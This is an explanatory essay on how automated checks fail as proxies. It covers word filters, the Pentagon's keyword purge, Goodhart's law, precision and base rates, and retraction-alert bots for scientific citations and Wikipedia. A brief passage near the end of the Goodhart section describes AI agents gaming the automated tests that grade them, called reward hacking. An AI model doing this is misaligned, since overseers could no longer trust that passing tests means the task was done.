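# When an automated check defeats its own purpose: proxy failure from retraction bots to AI agents

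## How an automated check stands in for a judgement

An automated check is a rule that a machine applies to every item in a large collection, so that nobody has to look at the items one by one. Examples include spam filters, fraud screens on card payments and the test suites that programmers run on new code. Somebody wants a judgement, such as whether a message is unwanted or a payment is honest, but cannot make it a million times, so they choose something a machine can measure and use that instead. Problems arise when the measurement doesn't match the judgement. In some checks the mismatch exists from the day they go live, while in others it appears only when people or programs start working to satisfy the check, which until then matched the judgement well enough.

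A word filter is about the simplest automated check there is. It searches text for strings of letters on a list and acts when it finds one. In 1996, Doug Blackie tried to sign up with the internet provider AOL, but its registration program refused him when he entered his home town, Scunthorpe, in the north of England. The second to fifth letters of the town's name spell an English obscenity, and the program was searching for that string anywhere in the text. RISKS Digest (1996), a forum on the dangers of computer systems, reported that after discussions with AOL's staff, Blackie discovered that the program would accept him if he entered his town as "Sconthorpe".

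AOL at first kept the rule and renamed the town. A spokeswoman told the local newspaper that it had done so "in order not to cause offense" and that technicians were working to remove the block (Smith, 2016, *What Made Scunthorpe Famous*). Until then, the only way past the filter was to enter a false address. Programmers still call this kind of mistake the Scunthorpe problem.

Blackie's case has four parts that are easy to confuse. The purpose is the outcome the designers want, here a service free of obscene account details. The proxy is the measurable thing that stands in for the purpose, here the presence of certain strings of letters. The rule turns the proxy into a verdict, and AOL's rule flagged any entry with a listed string anywhere in it. The action follows from the verdict, and here it was the refusal of Blackie's registration. A checker is any system that applies such a rule to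 pass or flag each item. A filter is a checker that also blocks or removes what it flags.

It helps to keep these apart because one can be repaired without changing the others. The Language Log post *Taboo toponymy* calls searches that match substrings much more dangerous than searches that match whole words. Whole-word matching would have let Scunthorpe through without changing the purpose, the word list or the action. Companies usually make a cruder repair by adding exemptions for particular words, which has dealt with the problem in most systems, according to The Independent's *Facebook bans users from promoting posts with the word ‘Scunthorpe’ in them*. An exemption only helps with a name that someone has already thought of or complained about.

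The same rule can trigger different actions. In 2016 Facebook allowed the word "Scunthorpe" in ordinary posts but blocked it when a band tried to pay to promote a post containing it. The news site OneNewsNow used software that replaced "gay" with "homosexual". Smith describes how in 2008 the site ran an Associated Press report about the sprinter Tyson Gay with his surname changed to "Homosexual". If the software had blocked the report, its absence would have been visible, but instead the site published it with the wrong name.

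### The Pentagon's key words

A much larger word search ran in 2025. On 26 February the US Department of Defense gave the military services a week to go through years of web pages, photographs and videos and remove any that promoted diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), the umbrella term for efforts to widen the representation of women and minorities. The Associated Press report *Pentagon flags 26,000 images for removal in DEI purge* (Copp, Baldor and Vineys, 2025) describes a database of more than 26,000 images that the services had marked for removal, including one of the Enola Gay, the B-29 bomber that dropped the atomic bomb on Hiroshima.

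The reporters said some photographs "seemed" to be on the list simply because the file included the word "gay". The list included service members with the surname Gay. It also included several pictures of a dredging project in California, apparently because a local engineer in them was called Gay, and a picture of Army biologists, apparently because the text said they were recording the gender of fish. Copp and colleagues could find no reason why other images were listed, including one titled "Minnesota brothers reunite in Kuwait".

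An Associated Press follow-up two weeks later supports the inference. In MPR News' *The Pentagon's DEI purge* (2025), unnamed officials say the department searched its websites for dozens of key words, including "gay", "bias" and "female". When a story or photograph contained one, the program added "DEI" to its web address, which flagged the item and led to its removal. The purpose was to take down material that promoted DEI, the proxy was the key words, and the rule was that one match was enough.

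Matching only whole words would have prevented the Scunthorpe error but not this one, because "Gay" is a whole word. The rule had no way to tell a name from a description. A department spokesman, Sean Parnell, later blamed "the realities of AI tools and other software" for the removal of important content. The officials also mentioned artificial intelligence, but the procedure they described is a word search, and a program from 1996 could have made the same mistakes.

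Removing the pages did more damage than the search rule alone would have. If the same search had produced a list for someone to read, that person could have seen in a few seconds that the fish biologists were a false match. Instead, workers were in many cases saving only screenshots of the pages, and officials told Copp and colleagues that restoring the originals would be difficult. On 7 March the department's "Rapid Response" account called reports about the Enola Gay fake news and denied that anyone was removing images of it, but at least two were still missing at the time of the follow-up report.

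### Counting the errors

A false positive is an item the checker flags even though nothing is wrong with it, judged by the check's purpose. A false negative is an item the checker passes even though it should have flagged it. Together they make up the proxy gap, the set of items for which applying the rule and judging by the purpose lead to different results.

Both definitions depend on the check's purpose, so nobody can count errors until that purpose is settled. The Enola Gay is a false positive on any reading of the Pentagon's order. But the services also deleted the story of Major Lisa Jaster, the first female Army Reserve graduate of the Army's Ranger School. Parnell said that "History is not DEI", which would make the deletion an error. Some officials told the Associated Press that they understood the order to require removing any "first" based on sex or race, even if it was historic.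 They had asked for guidance and were still waiting for it, so it remained unclear whether deleting Jaster's story was an error.

The two errors also seldom harm the same people to the same degree. Officials said Pentagon staff who were unsure about an item leaned towards removal, because a stray post left online could get a senior leader fired or disciplined. They did not suggest there was a comparable penalty for removing too much. Google faced a milder form of this imbalance in 2004, when its pornography filter, SafeSearch, was hiding the Sussex Archaeological Society because "Sussex" ends in "sex". Matt Cutts, the Google engineer who defended the filter, said the company was looking for the best trade-off of "precision, recall and safety", and that people who chose to switch the filter on mostly accepted some caution.

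Precision is the share of flagged items that deserve a flag. Recall is the share of items deserving a flag that get one. The base rate is the share of all items that deserve a flag, and it affects precision more than most people expect.

A hypothetical forum has 100,000 posts, of which 100 are abusive, so the base rate of abuse is 0.1%. Its filter correctly classifies 99% of the abusive posts and 99% of the harmless ones.

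| | Abusive posts | Harmless posts | All posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 99 | 999 | 1,098 |
| Passed | 1 | 98,901 | 98,902 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

The filter catches 99 of the 100 abusive posts, so its recall is 99%. It also flags 1% of the 99,900 harmless posts, which is 999. Only 99 of the 1,098 flags are correct, so precision is about 9%, and about ten out of eleven flags are on harmless posts. A rule that passed every post would catch no abuse, but its overall accuracy would be 99.9%, higher than the filter's.

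In general, write *p* for the base rate, *r* for recall and *f* for the share of harmless items that the checker wrongly flags. Then

precision = *pr* ÷ (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

The same filter, with *r* at 99% and *f* at 1%, reaches 50% precision when one post in a hundred is abusive, and about 92% when one in ten is. To get 90% precision at the original base rate, the forum's owners would have to cut wrong flags from one harmless post in a hundred to about one in nine thousand. A figure such as "99% accurate" is therefore of little use unless you know how rare the check's target is. The harm from the 999 wrong flags also depends on whether the filter sends those posts to a moderator, who would face an afternoon or two of dull work, or deletes them even though they are harmless.

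In the table, wrong flags are a small risk spread across everybody, but a real word filter can have a low average error rate while making all of its errors on the same few people. AOL's rule wrongly flagged everyone in Scunthorpe who typed the town's name correctly, every time they tried, while people in Leeds never had this problem with their own town's name.

### Goodhart's law

So far nobody has tried to beat the check. Goodhart's law is the standard name for what happens when somebody does. Once people use a measure as a target, it tends to lose its value as a measure.

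The British economist Charles Goodhart made the original remark in 1975 at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference. He was discussing monetary targeting, the policy of steering an economy by controlling the growth of its money supply, and suggested that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control ...". He called this a throwaway remark, according to Radix UK's *Goodhart’s Law and the multiple covid cock-ups*.

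The American psychologist Donald Campbell made a similar statement about social statistics. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes it as arguably the earlier of the two. Campbell argued that the more a society relies on a number to make decisions, the stronger the pressure to corrupt that number, and the more the number will "distort and corrupt the social processes" it is meant to track.

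The best-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *'Improving ratings'* (1997), which is about the auditing of British universities. Her example was the upper-second-class degree. The more everyone expects a student to get one, the less it distinguishes one student from another.

Strathern's sentence is catchy enough that people now apply it to nearly any bad metric, but Goodhart's version was more specific. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart’s Law?*, explicitly excludes spurious statistics. The law concerns real regularities that depend heavily on the institutions in place when someone collected the data. Manheim and Garrabrant use a still narrower definition, in which a Goodhart effect occurs when optimisation causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse.

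By that standard, the block on Scunthorpe was not a Goodhart effect. The town had its name long before AOL had a filter, and Blackie was only trying to give his address. The rule was wrong from its first day and would have stayed just as wrong for as long as AOL kept it. For the same reason, the Enola Gay case was not a Goodhart effect either.

People also learn to evade filters. Smith describes how early internet users spelled obscenities with digits and symbols, which readers understood and filters missed. He also cites the broadcaster Tom Scott, who observed that once one pupil in a classroom knows a way round a filter, all their friends soon know it too. Michael Veale, a researcher at University College London, gave a nastier example in Vice's *Life on the Internet Is Hard When Your Last Name is ‘Butts’*. He said abusers had begun to use brand names such as "Googles" and "Skypes" as code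 words for the groups they were attacking, and a platform can hardly block those names. A list of slurs that matches current abuse quite well may therefore stop matching it as abusers change how they write.

Suppose the abusive users in the invented forum learn to swap letters for symbols, and the filter now catches 20 of their 100 posts instead of 99. Harmless users have no reason to change anything, so the 999 wrong flags remain. Precision drops from 9% to about 2%, even though the rule is the same.

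The same filter can block a harmless word and still let people get around it. In 2020 a substring error in Twitter's filter kept the surname of Dominic Cummings, an adviser to the British prime minister, out of the trending topics because it begins with a vulgar word. Misspellings such as "cummnings" trended instead, as explained in a Guardian report quoted in Language Log's *The Scunthorpe effect rides again*, and Twitter's own auto-complete suggested them. Blackie had found the same workaround in 1996.

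A test before launch can find a rule that is wrong from the start, but it cannot find one that will fail later, because the test sample dates from before anyone had a reason to evade the rule. Running AOL's filter over a list of British towns, for example, would have flagged Scunthorpe. How soon a rule of the second kind fails depends on the optimisation pressure, meaning how hard a person, an institution or a program searches for whatever scores well on the proxy. A program that tries thousands of variants and keeps the best scorer applies far more pressure than a bored pupil does, and in simple cases mathematicians can work out when further selection stops helping. AI agents, which are language models that act with software tools over many steps, can apply that kind of pressure to the automated tests that grade them. Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent scores well without doing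 the intended task.

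## RetractoBot: emailing authors who cite retracted papers

RetractoBot is a program from the University of Oxford that emails scientists when a journal has retracted a paper they cited. Nobody gains by evading it, so its mistakes come from the rule itself, as AOL's did.

A retraction is a journal's public notice that readers should no longer rely on a paper it published. The paper usually stays online, ideally labelled as retracted. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals, tells editors to retract a paper when there is clear evidence that its findings are unreliable, or when it contains unethical research, plagiarism or previously published work, according to The Publication Plan's *What to do if you cite a paper that is later retracted* (2016). Around 0.04% of papers were retracted as of 2018, according to The Publication Plan's *A bot is monitoring new publications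 for retracted article citations*.

Other scientists often keep citing retracted papers. *Citations of microRNA Biomarker Articles That Were Retracted* looked at 887 retracted papers on microRNA (small molecules that regulate genes) and found that about 70% were cited after retraction. A meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies, can be wrong because it includes a retracted trial. A retracted paper can also do damage indirectly. *Continued use of retracted papers* (Hsiao and Schneider, 2022) describes an earlier case study of one retracted paper. Thirty-five later papers described its methods or results, and 161 more papers cited those 35. Of the 161, 23 relied on information from the retracted paper without citing it, so a search for its citations would never find them.

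Many of these authors probably don't know the paper they cited was retracted. Hsiao and Schneider mention a check in which PubMed, the US government's index of biomedical research, labelled all 150 retracted papers in the sample as retracted, while another database, CINAHL, labelled none. Someone who saved the PDF before the retraction also has little reason to look the paper up again.

### From a list of papers to an email

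RetractoBot finds papers that PubMed has tagged as a "Retracted publication", then identifies every paper that cites them and alerts the citing authors, according to the description that accompanies its code. The citation data come from Scopus, a database owned by the publisher Elsevier, because nobody maintains a free and complete record of citations. On its project page, *RetractoBot*, the Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science reports totals of more than 20,000 retracted papers and over 400,000 papers citing them. The program can email only authors whose contact details are public.

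RetractoBot also emails authors who cited a paper before its retraction, the people the institute had most in mind. Tools already existed to catch retracted references while an author was writing or submitting a manuscript, but the institute knew of no other project that contacted authors after publication. Authors who cited a paper before its retraction probably also outnumber those who cited one afterwards. Hsiao and Schneider found 48,134 passages citing retracted papers, of which 59% appeared before the year of the retraction, 28% after it, and nearly all the rest during it.

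The institute says it wants to make retraction notices more visible. By that standard, a researcher who cited a respectable paper in good faith in 2012 and never heard that the journal retracted it in 2015 should get an email. That researcher then has to work out whether their own conclusions still hold, which is the first step The Publication Plan recommends. If the aim were to catch careless authors, most of the emails would be false positives.

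RetractoBot's proxy is a citation link to a paper on its list of retracted papers, and one link is enough to trigger an email. RetractoBot looks up which papers journals have retracted. A filter that had to guess would raise too many wrong flags, because the base rate is only 0.04%. The list contains few wrong entries. When Hsiao and Schneider ran the PubMed search in August 2020, they found four errors among 7,813 results, all of them retraction notices that PubMed had indexed as retracted papers.

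The number of retractions the list misses is harder to estimate. Sebo and Sebo cite a comparison of Crossref, the Retraction Watch Database, Scopus and Web of Science in which only 3% of retracted publications were indexed consistently across all four. The comparison did not include PubMed, but with agreement so low, any single list is likely to have gaps.

Retraction is also only a proxy for a paper being wrong. A journal may retract a paper because the author had already published it elsewhere, and its findings may still be good. Many bad papers are never retracted.

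### Andrew Gelman's citation

In January 2024 Andrew Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University, received an email with the subject line "RetractoBot: You cited a retracted paper". The paper was a 2014 study by Michael LaCour and Donald Green, which the journal *Science* retracted in 2015 after other researchers found irregularities in its survey data. Gelman and his co-authors had cited it in a 2017 article because they already knew it was no good.

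The passage is about replication in political science, which traditionally means rerunning a published analysis with the same data and code. Gelman and his co-authors argued that this is worth doing because it can catch sloppy work, such as an economics paper by Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff with an error in its Excel spreadsheet, and one by Richard Tol that needed nearly as many corrections as it had data points. They added that going back to the raw data can also expose mistakes, and gave LaCour and Green's survey as the example. Their argument depended on that study's data being bad and didn't rely on its findings.

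RetractoBot could not detect what was written about a retracted paper, because a citation database records the citation but not the citing sentence. Gelman didn't blame the program and found its message funny.

The same passage shows the opposite error. Gelman thinks journals should have retracted both the Reinhart and Rogoff paper and the Tol paper, but they retracted neither. RetractoBot therefore doesn't email authors who cite them, and Google Scholar listed more than 5,000 citations for Reinhart and Rogoff alone. Gelman guessed that many of those, like his own, cited the paper as an example of poor work, but presumably some did not.

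Many journals follow guidance from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE). Its *Recommendations for the Conduct, Reporting, Editing, and Publication of Scholarly Work* makes authors responsible for checking that they cite no retracted articles "except in the context of referring to the retraction". For journals indexed in MEDLINE, the core of PubMed, the committee treats PubMed as the authority on which articles are retracted. RetractoBot works from the same list, so it automates the prohibition quite faithfully, but it leaves out the exception because applying it would require reading the sentence that cites the article.

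Gelman's citation doesn't clearly satisfy the editors' rule, though the rule didn't bind him because the article was outside medicine. The paragraph called the data mistaken and pointed to a 2015 piece by Gelman, but it did not mention a retraction. A reader would learn to distrust the study without learning that the journal had withdrawn it, and a strict editor might have asked him to add the word "retracted". The email to Gelman was a false positive if the purpose is to stop people from relying on withdrawn findings, but it was reasonable if the purpose is for every reader to know a paper's status.

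### How often authors acknowledge a retraction

Gelman's case matters more if people often cite retracted papers knowingly, and Hsiao and Schneider's count gives some idea of how often they do. They searched about two million open-access articles for sentences or table cells that cited any of the retracted papers in PubMed. They classed a citation as post-retraction only if it appeared after the calendar year of the retraction, so that its author had some time to find out. Of the 13,252 post-retraction passages, 722 (5.4%) acknowledged the retraction.

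Suppose a checker flags every one of the 13,252. It is right about 12,530 of them, so its precision is about 95%, against 9% for the invented forum's filter. But the figure says nothing about how well the checker distinguishes good citations from bad ones. In the precision formula, *r* and *f* are both 100% when a rule flags everything, and the formula reduces to

precision = *p*.

Precision then equals the base rate, which here is the share of authors who did not acknowledge the retraction (95%). The checker also flags all 722 passages whose authors did acknowledge it.

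Papers also vary widely around the average. Hsiao and Schneider collected results from earlier studies, and the last column below shows the precision a flag-everything rule would have had in some of them.

| Retracted work | Post-retraction citations examined | Acknowledged the retraction | Precision if all are flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubMed papers, Hsiao and Schneider's own count | 13,252 | 722 | 94.6% |
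| 46 psychology papers | 131 | 21 | 84.0% |
| Two Covid-19 papers | 200 | 95 | 52.5% |
| Andrew Wakefield's paper on the MMR vaccine and autism, cited 2011–2018 | 502 | 360 | 28.3% |

The rule does worse on more notorious retractions. *The Lancet* fully retracted Wakefield's paper in 2010, and most people who have cited it since then have noted the retraction, so seven out of ten flags on those citations would be wrong. LaCour and Green's paper was also notorious, so Gelman's experience is less of a fluke than it seems from the 5.4%.

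The wrong flags also tend to affect particular kinds of author. People who write systematic reviews have to list the studies they left out and explain why, and 35 of the 722 passages did that. Another 33 came from work that studied the retracted papers themselves. Someone who researches scientific fraud for a living could get a wrong flag with nearly every article, as people in Scunthorpe did whenever they typed their address.

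The 5.4% is probably somewhat too low. To find acknowledgements, Hsiao and Schneider searched the citing sentence for "retract", "withdr" and "error", and the five sentences on either side for the first two. They also counted papers that cited the retraction notice itself. These searches produced 711 passages, which they then read one by one. A hundred turned out to have nothing to do with a retraction, because the words came from phrases such as "neurite retraction", "withdrawal symptoms" and "error rate". This is the Scunthorpe problem again, and here a person caught it. (The final 722 consists of the remaining 611 passages and 111 other mentions in the same papers.)

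Reading the matches removed the false ones, but it couldn't recover acknowledgements that used other words, such as Gelman's. He wrote "mistakes", which was not on the list, and the paragraph he quoted from the article contains neither "retract" nor "withdr". The search would have counted his citation in that paragraph as failing to acknowledge the retraction. Nobody knows how many of the 12,530 acknowledged a retraction in other words.

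To skip authors who mention the retraction, RetractoBot would need to run a similar search on the full text of each citing paper, which Hsiao and Schneider could get only by limiting themselves to open-access articles in a standard format. If nobody had read the results, their search would also have counted those hundred irrelevant passages as mentions of the retraction. People find citations hard to interpret too. When a second person classified the purpose of 100 of the 722 passages, agreement with the first was 0.63 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. One of the categories they interpreted differently was "example of problematic science", where Gelman's citation would go.

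scite Reference Check, a commercial tool, has the same blind spot. It launched in November 2020 and scans the PDFs of new articles for references to retracted papers, then posts both the citing and the retracted paper on Twitter, according to infoDOCKET's *New Bot Flags Scientific Studies that Cite Retracted Papers* (2021). The Publication Plan concedes that it will wrongly flag citations that properly state that the article was retracted, but expects few false positives because authors rarely state it. That is the base-rate argument again. It is fair enough for biomedicine as a whole, but it would have failed badly for Wakefield's paper.

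### The randomised trial

The Oxford group built RetractoBot to find out whether telling authors about retractions changes what scientists cite. According to the trial protocol, *RetractoBot* (Wartolowska, Irving and colleagues, 2019), people had suggested contacting authors before, but it had seemed too difficult and nobody had tried it. The primary outcome, on which the trial would mainly be judged, was the citation rate of the retracted papers over 12 months. A 24-month follow-up and an analysis of authors' feedback were secondary.

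DeVito, Cunningham and Goldacre report the first-year results in *Notifying Authors That They Have Cited a Retracted Article*. They took retracted articles in PubMed published since 2000 and used a computer to randomly assign each one to an intervention or control group. RetractoBot emailed authors who had cited any of the 7,958 articles in the intervention group and sent no emails about the 7,963 in the control group. The emails included an optional question about whether the author had known of the retractions, and invited comments. Between 8 January and 7 February 2024, 246,749 emails went to deliverable addresses.

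Counting ran from 8 May 2024 to 7 May 2025. It began three months after the last email because an article already in press in February could not have changed in response. The control group received no sham email, so the trial was unblinded. This matters less than it would in a drug trial because the outcome was a count from a database. The researchers compared the two groups with a negative binomial model, a standard method for counts that vary widely, and adjusted for the number of years since each article's publication.

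The emails made no detectable difference. The estimated effect on the mean citation rate was −0.007, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.055 to 0.041, and every sensitivity analysis the researchers had planned in advance gave the same answer. If the figure is a difference in citations per article, as the wording suggests, even the favourable end of the interval amounts to about one citation fewer for every 18 retracted articles. (The abstract also gives 7,939 and 7,943 "citations" in the two groups after the removal of outliers. These are only 19 and 20 below the numbers of articles randomised, so they are probably counts of articles.)

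There are several possible reasons. The emails went to people who had already cited an article, but the study counted new citations by anybody, including people RetractoBot had never emailed. For many of the articles, there can't have been many citations left to prevent. In Hsiao and Schneider's data, half of retracted papers had at most two citations after the year of retraction, and three-quarters had at most six. DeVito and colleagues suggest that reference management software increasingly warns researchers about retractions anyway. Such warnings would lower citations in both groups and leave fewer for the emails to prevent.

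Warnings may also come too late. The Scientist's *Integrity concerns fail to slow citation of problematic papers* covers a preprint on 172 papers that its authors had reported to journals over integrity concerns. When journals published a notice, it came on average five years after the paper. Citations followed much the same pattern with or without a notice, peaking roughly four to five and a half years after publication and then declining.

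The outcome measure is a citation count, which, like RetractoBot, doesn't take into account why a paper was cited. An author who reads the email and then starts writing "since retracted" beside the reference has done what the medical editors ask, but the count stays the same. If the author publishes a correction that cites the retracted paper, the count goes up. If the author deletes the reference but keeps the claim, the count goes down even though readers are worse off than before.

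The citation count is a reasonable measure as long as the share of citations that acknowledge the retraction stays constant. It is objective and easy to collect, and if about 95% of post-retraction citations fail to mention the retraction, the total should track the bad ones closely. But the emails might change that share. If they had doubled it from 5.4% to 10.8% without changing the total, that would have been a real success, but the trial would have found no effect on its primary outcome. To detect the change, someone would have had to read a sample of the new citations from both groups.

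So the trial is good evidence that a large round of emails does not noticeably reduce the number of citations within a year or so. It does not show whether the recipients now cite retracted work more carefully. The researchers plan a longer follow-up to see whether an effect appears, but counting citations for longer still won't show how carefully recipients cite.

### What a mistaken email costs

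The obvious defence of RetractoBot is that its mistakes do almost no harm. Gelman lost a minute and joked about it. The email didn't remove his article or go to anyone else, and its literal claim, that he had cited a retracted paper, was true. It also went to the person best placed to judge whether the citation was a problem, since authors generally know why they cited something.

The survey supports this defence up to a point. Of the 15,667 authors who answered, 12,631, or 80.6%, had not known about any of the retractions listed in the email. But the program also writes to people who cited a paper before its retraction, so the answers don't show that the respondents had been careless or that their conclusions needed changing. The percentage also isn't a safe estimate for everyone who got an email, because there was only about one response for every 16 emails, and someone who already knew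 about the retraction had less reason to reply.

Fewer people sent comments, but these were mostly favourable. DeVito and colleagues received 482 substantive replies by email and classed 278 (57.7%) as positive about the project. The other 204 were neutral, negative, mixed or something else. According to Academica's *Researchers build tools to identify the research papers built on retracted studies*, DeVito said that many authors were grateful but some felt the notices cast needless doubt on their research. Guillaume Cabanac of the University of Toulouse, who built a separate tool for finding papers that rely on retracted work, said the same. The subject line "You cited a retracted paper" can easily come across as an accusation, especially to someone who cited the paper years before the journal withdrew it.

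Even so, the defence seems right for an email. More than 12,000 people learned something they had reason to want to know, and the drawbacks were some irritation and a lot of messages to delete. Adding the date of the retraction and a note that the author may have had good reason to cite the paper would remove some of the irritation. Neither change would require the program to interpret any text.

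However, this defence depends on RetractoBot only sending emails. RetractionBot, a separate program that tags citations of retracted papers on Wikipedia, puts its flags where readers can see them, and editors decide what to do. scite's bot posted its matches on Twitter, where strangers could see from a wrong flag that a careful author had cited a retracted paper, but not that the author had acknowledged the retraction. If a journal used the same rule to reject manuscripts automatically, it would reject systematic reviews for explaining which studies they had excluded. How much human checking a flag needs before anyone acts on it depends largely on the harm a wrong flag would do. scite also sells a private version, which checks the references in an uploaded manuscript for a small fee. Authors who use it can ignore wrong flags and still have time to fix any references that were flagged correctly.

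## Wikipedia's RetractionBot: flagging citations and leaving the decision to editors

RetractionBot adds a warning to Wikipedia articles that cite retracted papers. Anyone can see the warning and any volunteer editor can act on it, whereas RetractoBot's emails reach only the authors concerned.

In 2012 an editor asked Wikipedia's medicine project whether a program could find citations of retracted papers in its articles. Another volunteer searched PubMed and matched 138 of roughly 4,000 retractions to papers cited on Wikipedia. Editors then created a template, a reusable block of text that anyone can insert in a page, and added it by hand or with semi-automatic tools, according to *RetractionBot is back to life!* (Headbomb, 2024), an article in Wikipedia's volunteer newspaper, the Signpost. Sam Walton wrote the first version of RetractionBot, which ran for a few months in 2019. A new maintainer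 had it working again by June 2024.

### From a database entry to a red notice

The current version first downloads the Retraction Watch Database, which had nearly 40,000 entries in 2024. The news site Retraction Watch maintains it. The bot takes each entry's DOI, a permanent code that a publisher assigns to a paper, and its PMID, the paper's number in PubMed. It then looks for the same codes in Wikipedia's citations.

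When the bot finds a match, it inserts the template at the end of the reference. A reader who scrolls to the reference list sees a red notice that the paper is retracted, with links to the details. The sentence that relies on the paper looks unchanged. The bot also tags papers under an expression of concern, a journal's warning that a paper may be unreliable.

An editor then has to work out how much the article depends on the paper. Headbomb's suggestions range from replacing one reference to rewriting a whole section. If the article cites the paper deliberately, for example in an account of the scandal, the editor adds "intentional=yes" to the template. This removes the red notice but keeps the link to the retraction, and it moves the article from a list of unreviewed cases to a list of intentional ones. Walton programmed the original bot to skip any citation that already had the template,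 so it wouldn't tag these citations again.

Like RetractoBot with Gelman's article, RetractionBot cannot determine why someone cited a paper. But on Wikipedia, one person can work out the reason and record it where everyone else will find it.

### What the volunteers checked

Walton applied on 21 April 2019 for permission to run the bot and received it a week later. The discussion, Wikipedia's *Bots/Requests for approval/RetractionBot* (2019), covers the first version, which took its list of retractions from Crossref, a registry where publishers record DOIs. The list had 3,974 entries, and a dry run matched 169 citations.

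The bot would edit only encyclopaedia articles, look for DOIs only inside footnotes, and append the template without deleting any citations or changing any sentences. Walton put an off switch for it on a Wikipedia page. Headbomb, who reviewed the application, allowed a trial of 25 edits.

Walton made the first five edits one at a time, checked each, and found that his database had cut off a long DOI. He also found a DOI that didn't work because Crossref's record had a stray "ret" at the end. Headbomb asked about citations typed as plain text, which would be very tricky for a program to handle, and suggested that the bot list them for people to tag by hand. Walton thought this was worth trying after approval.

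All of these were errors in handling citations. Nobody in the discussion asked whether the papers on Crossref's list had really been retracted, and the bot was eventually stopped because some had not. It had tagged several reviews from Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence, although Cochrane had never retracted them. Headbomb says only that this happened for "technical reasons". Walton's application may explain them, as it says the list included papers that Crossref flagged as "retracted or withdrawn". Cochrane often marks a review "withdrawn" when new evidence makes it out of date, according to Retraction Watch's *New system for flagging retracted papers finds scores of them*.

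The trial could easily have missed this. If five of the 169 matches had been Cochrane reviews, a random sample of 25 would have missed all five about 44% of the time. Even a sample that included one might not have exposed the problem, because Walton was checking that the bot behaved as he intended, and he intended it to tag papers that Crossref listed as withdrawn.

Walton never got round to fixing the problem behind the small number of false positives, so the bot stayed off and tagged no new retractions for about five years. Switching it off probably caused far more false negatives, but these were much harder to notice.

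### Four databases that disagree

Switching to the Retraction Watch Database gave the new version about ten times as many entries, but retraction databases often disagree about which publications are retracted. In *Assessing the Agreement in Retraction Indexing Across 4 Multidisciplinary Sources*, Schneider, Lee and colleagues (2023) combined the lists from Crossref, Retraction Watch, Scopus and Web of Science. Of the 49,924 publications that at least one database marked as retracted, all four marked only 1,593, or about 3%.

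That figure overstates the databases' failures, since a database can't mark a paper it doesn't cover. Databases disagreed on 10,512 publications, or 21%, with one marking the paper as retracted and another covering it without a mark. The remaining 37,819, about three-quarters of the total, were missing from at least one database, but every database that covered them agreed. Scopus lacked retraction marks most often, for 32% of the listed publications it covered, compared with 7% for Crossref and 4% for Web of Science.

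The combined list also included entries that weren't retracted papers. Schneider and colleagues checked 201 entries by hand and found that only 115 (57%) were retracted publications, while 59 (29%) were retraction notices. The few errors in PubMed's list were also retraction notices. The sample came from all four lists together, so it can't be used to estimate the error rate of Retraction Watch's list. But if a notice were listed as a retracted paper, RetractionBot could flag a citation that an editor probably added to tell readers about the retraction.

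A paper's status can also change. Si, Salami and Schneider (2025) published a dataset of DOIs that Crossref marked as retracted in April 2023 but no longer did in July 2024. A tag that matched the list when the bot added it may therefore be out of date a year later.

### How long the citations last

In *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia*, Shi, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured how long editors take to deal with retracted papers on English Wikipedia. They found 1,181 citations of 833 retracted papers in 900 articles, counting each paper once per article. They searched 824,079 past revisions of those articles to find when each citation appeared and when editors repaired it. One of the researchers also read the first revision containing each citation to see whether its text mentioned a retraction.

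| When an editor added the citation | Citations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before the retraction | 608 | 51.5% |
| After it, without mentioning it in the text | 237 | 20.1% |
| After it, mentioning it in the text | 336 | 28.4% |

The 845 citations that didn't mention a retraction, 71.6% of the total, needed repair at some point. In most of these cases, the editor had added the citation before the journal retracted the paper, so nobody had been careless.

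Of the 573 citations that editors added after a retraction, 59% mentioned the retraction. Hsiao and Schneider's figure for the biomedical literature was 5.4%. The two studies counted differently, but the gap is wide enough that people are probably citing for different reasons. Wikipedia articles may often cite a retracted paper because of the controversy around it. This makes the "intentional" mark more useful than it would be in a medical journal. If the bot had tagged all 1,181 citations, more than a quarter of the tags would have been on citations that mentioned the retraction from the start.

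Shi and colleagues counted a citation as repaired if an editor removed it or put a warning in the article's text. The bot's tag in the reference list didn't count, because casual readers may never look there. By 24 October 2024 editors had removed 464 of the 845 citations and added warnings to 103, leaving 278 (33%) unrepaired. A removal counted even if the claim stayed in the article without a source. Criticizing the paper without mentioning its retraction didn't make a new citation acceptable, but a "better source needed" tag in the text counted as a repair.

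The median time to repair a citation was 1,344 days, or 3.68 years, measured from when the paper was both retracted and cited on the page. This figure covers 762 citations and excludes the other 83, which editors had repaired before the journal retracted the paper. The median was 228 days in the physical sciences, 1,846 in the health sciences and 2,720 in the life sciences.

Laura Kurek, a University of Michigan researcher who was not involved in the study, was less concerned about the results. In Retraction Watch's *Some Wikipedia citations to retracted papers persist for years, study finds*, she noted that retracted papers make up less than 0.1% of the 1.6 million scientific papers cited on Wikipedia, and said that "Wikipedia eventually gets it right". Haohan Shi answered that the low share, 0.034%, only reflects how rare retractions are. Shi has the better argument, because the share would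 be tiny even if Wikipedia left every retracted paper in place.

### Whether the bot speeds up repairs

Editors hadn't repaired 278 of the citations, so nobody knows how long those repairs will take. Leaving these citations out would make editors look faster than they are. Survival analysis can include them because it uses the number of days each had already gone without repair.

Shi and colleagues used a version of the Cox model, which estimates the hazard: the rate at which editors repair the citations that still need it at a given moment. In simplified form,

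*h*(*t*) = *h*₀(*t*) × exp(*βB*(*t*) + other terms).

Here *t* is the time since the citation began to need repair, and *h*₀ is the baseline rate for its academic field. *B*(*t*) is 0 until the bot tags the citation and 1 afterwards. The other terms account for things like the paper's citation count and the number of people who have edited the page. The hazard ratio, exp(*β*), compares the repair rates of tagged and untagged citations that are otherwise alike.

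Tagged citations were repaired at 2.34 times the rate of untagged ones (hazard ratio; 95% confidence interval 1.91 to 2.86). If untagged citations were repaired at a constant rate, with a median time to repair of four years, the median for tagged citations would be about one year and eight months.

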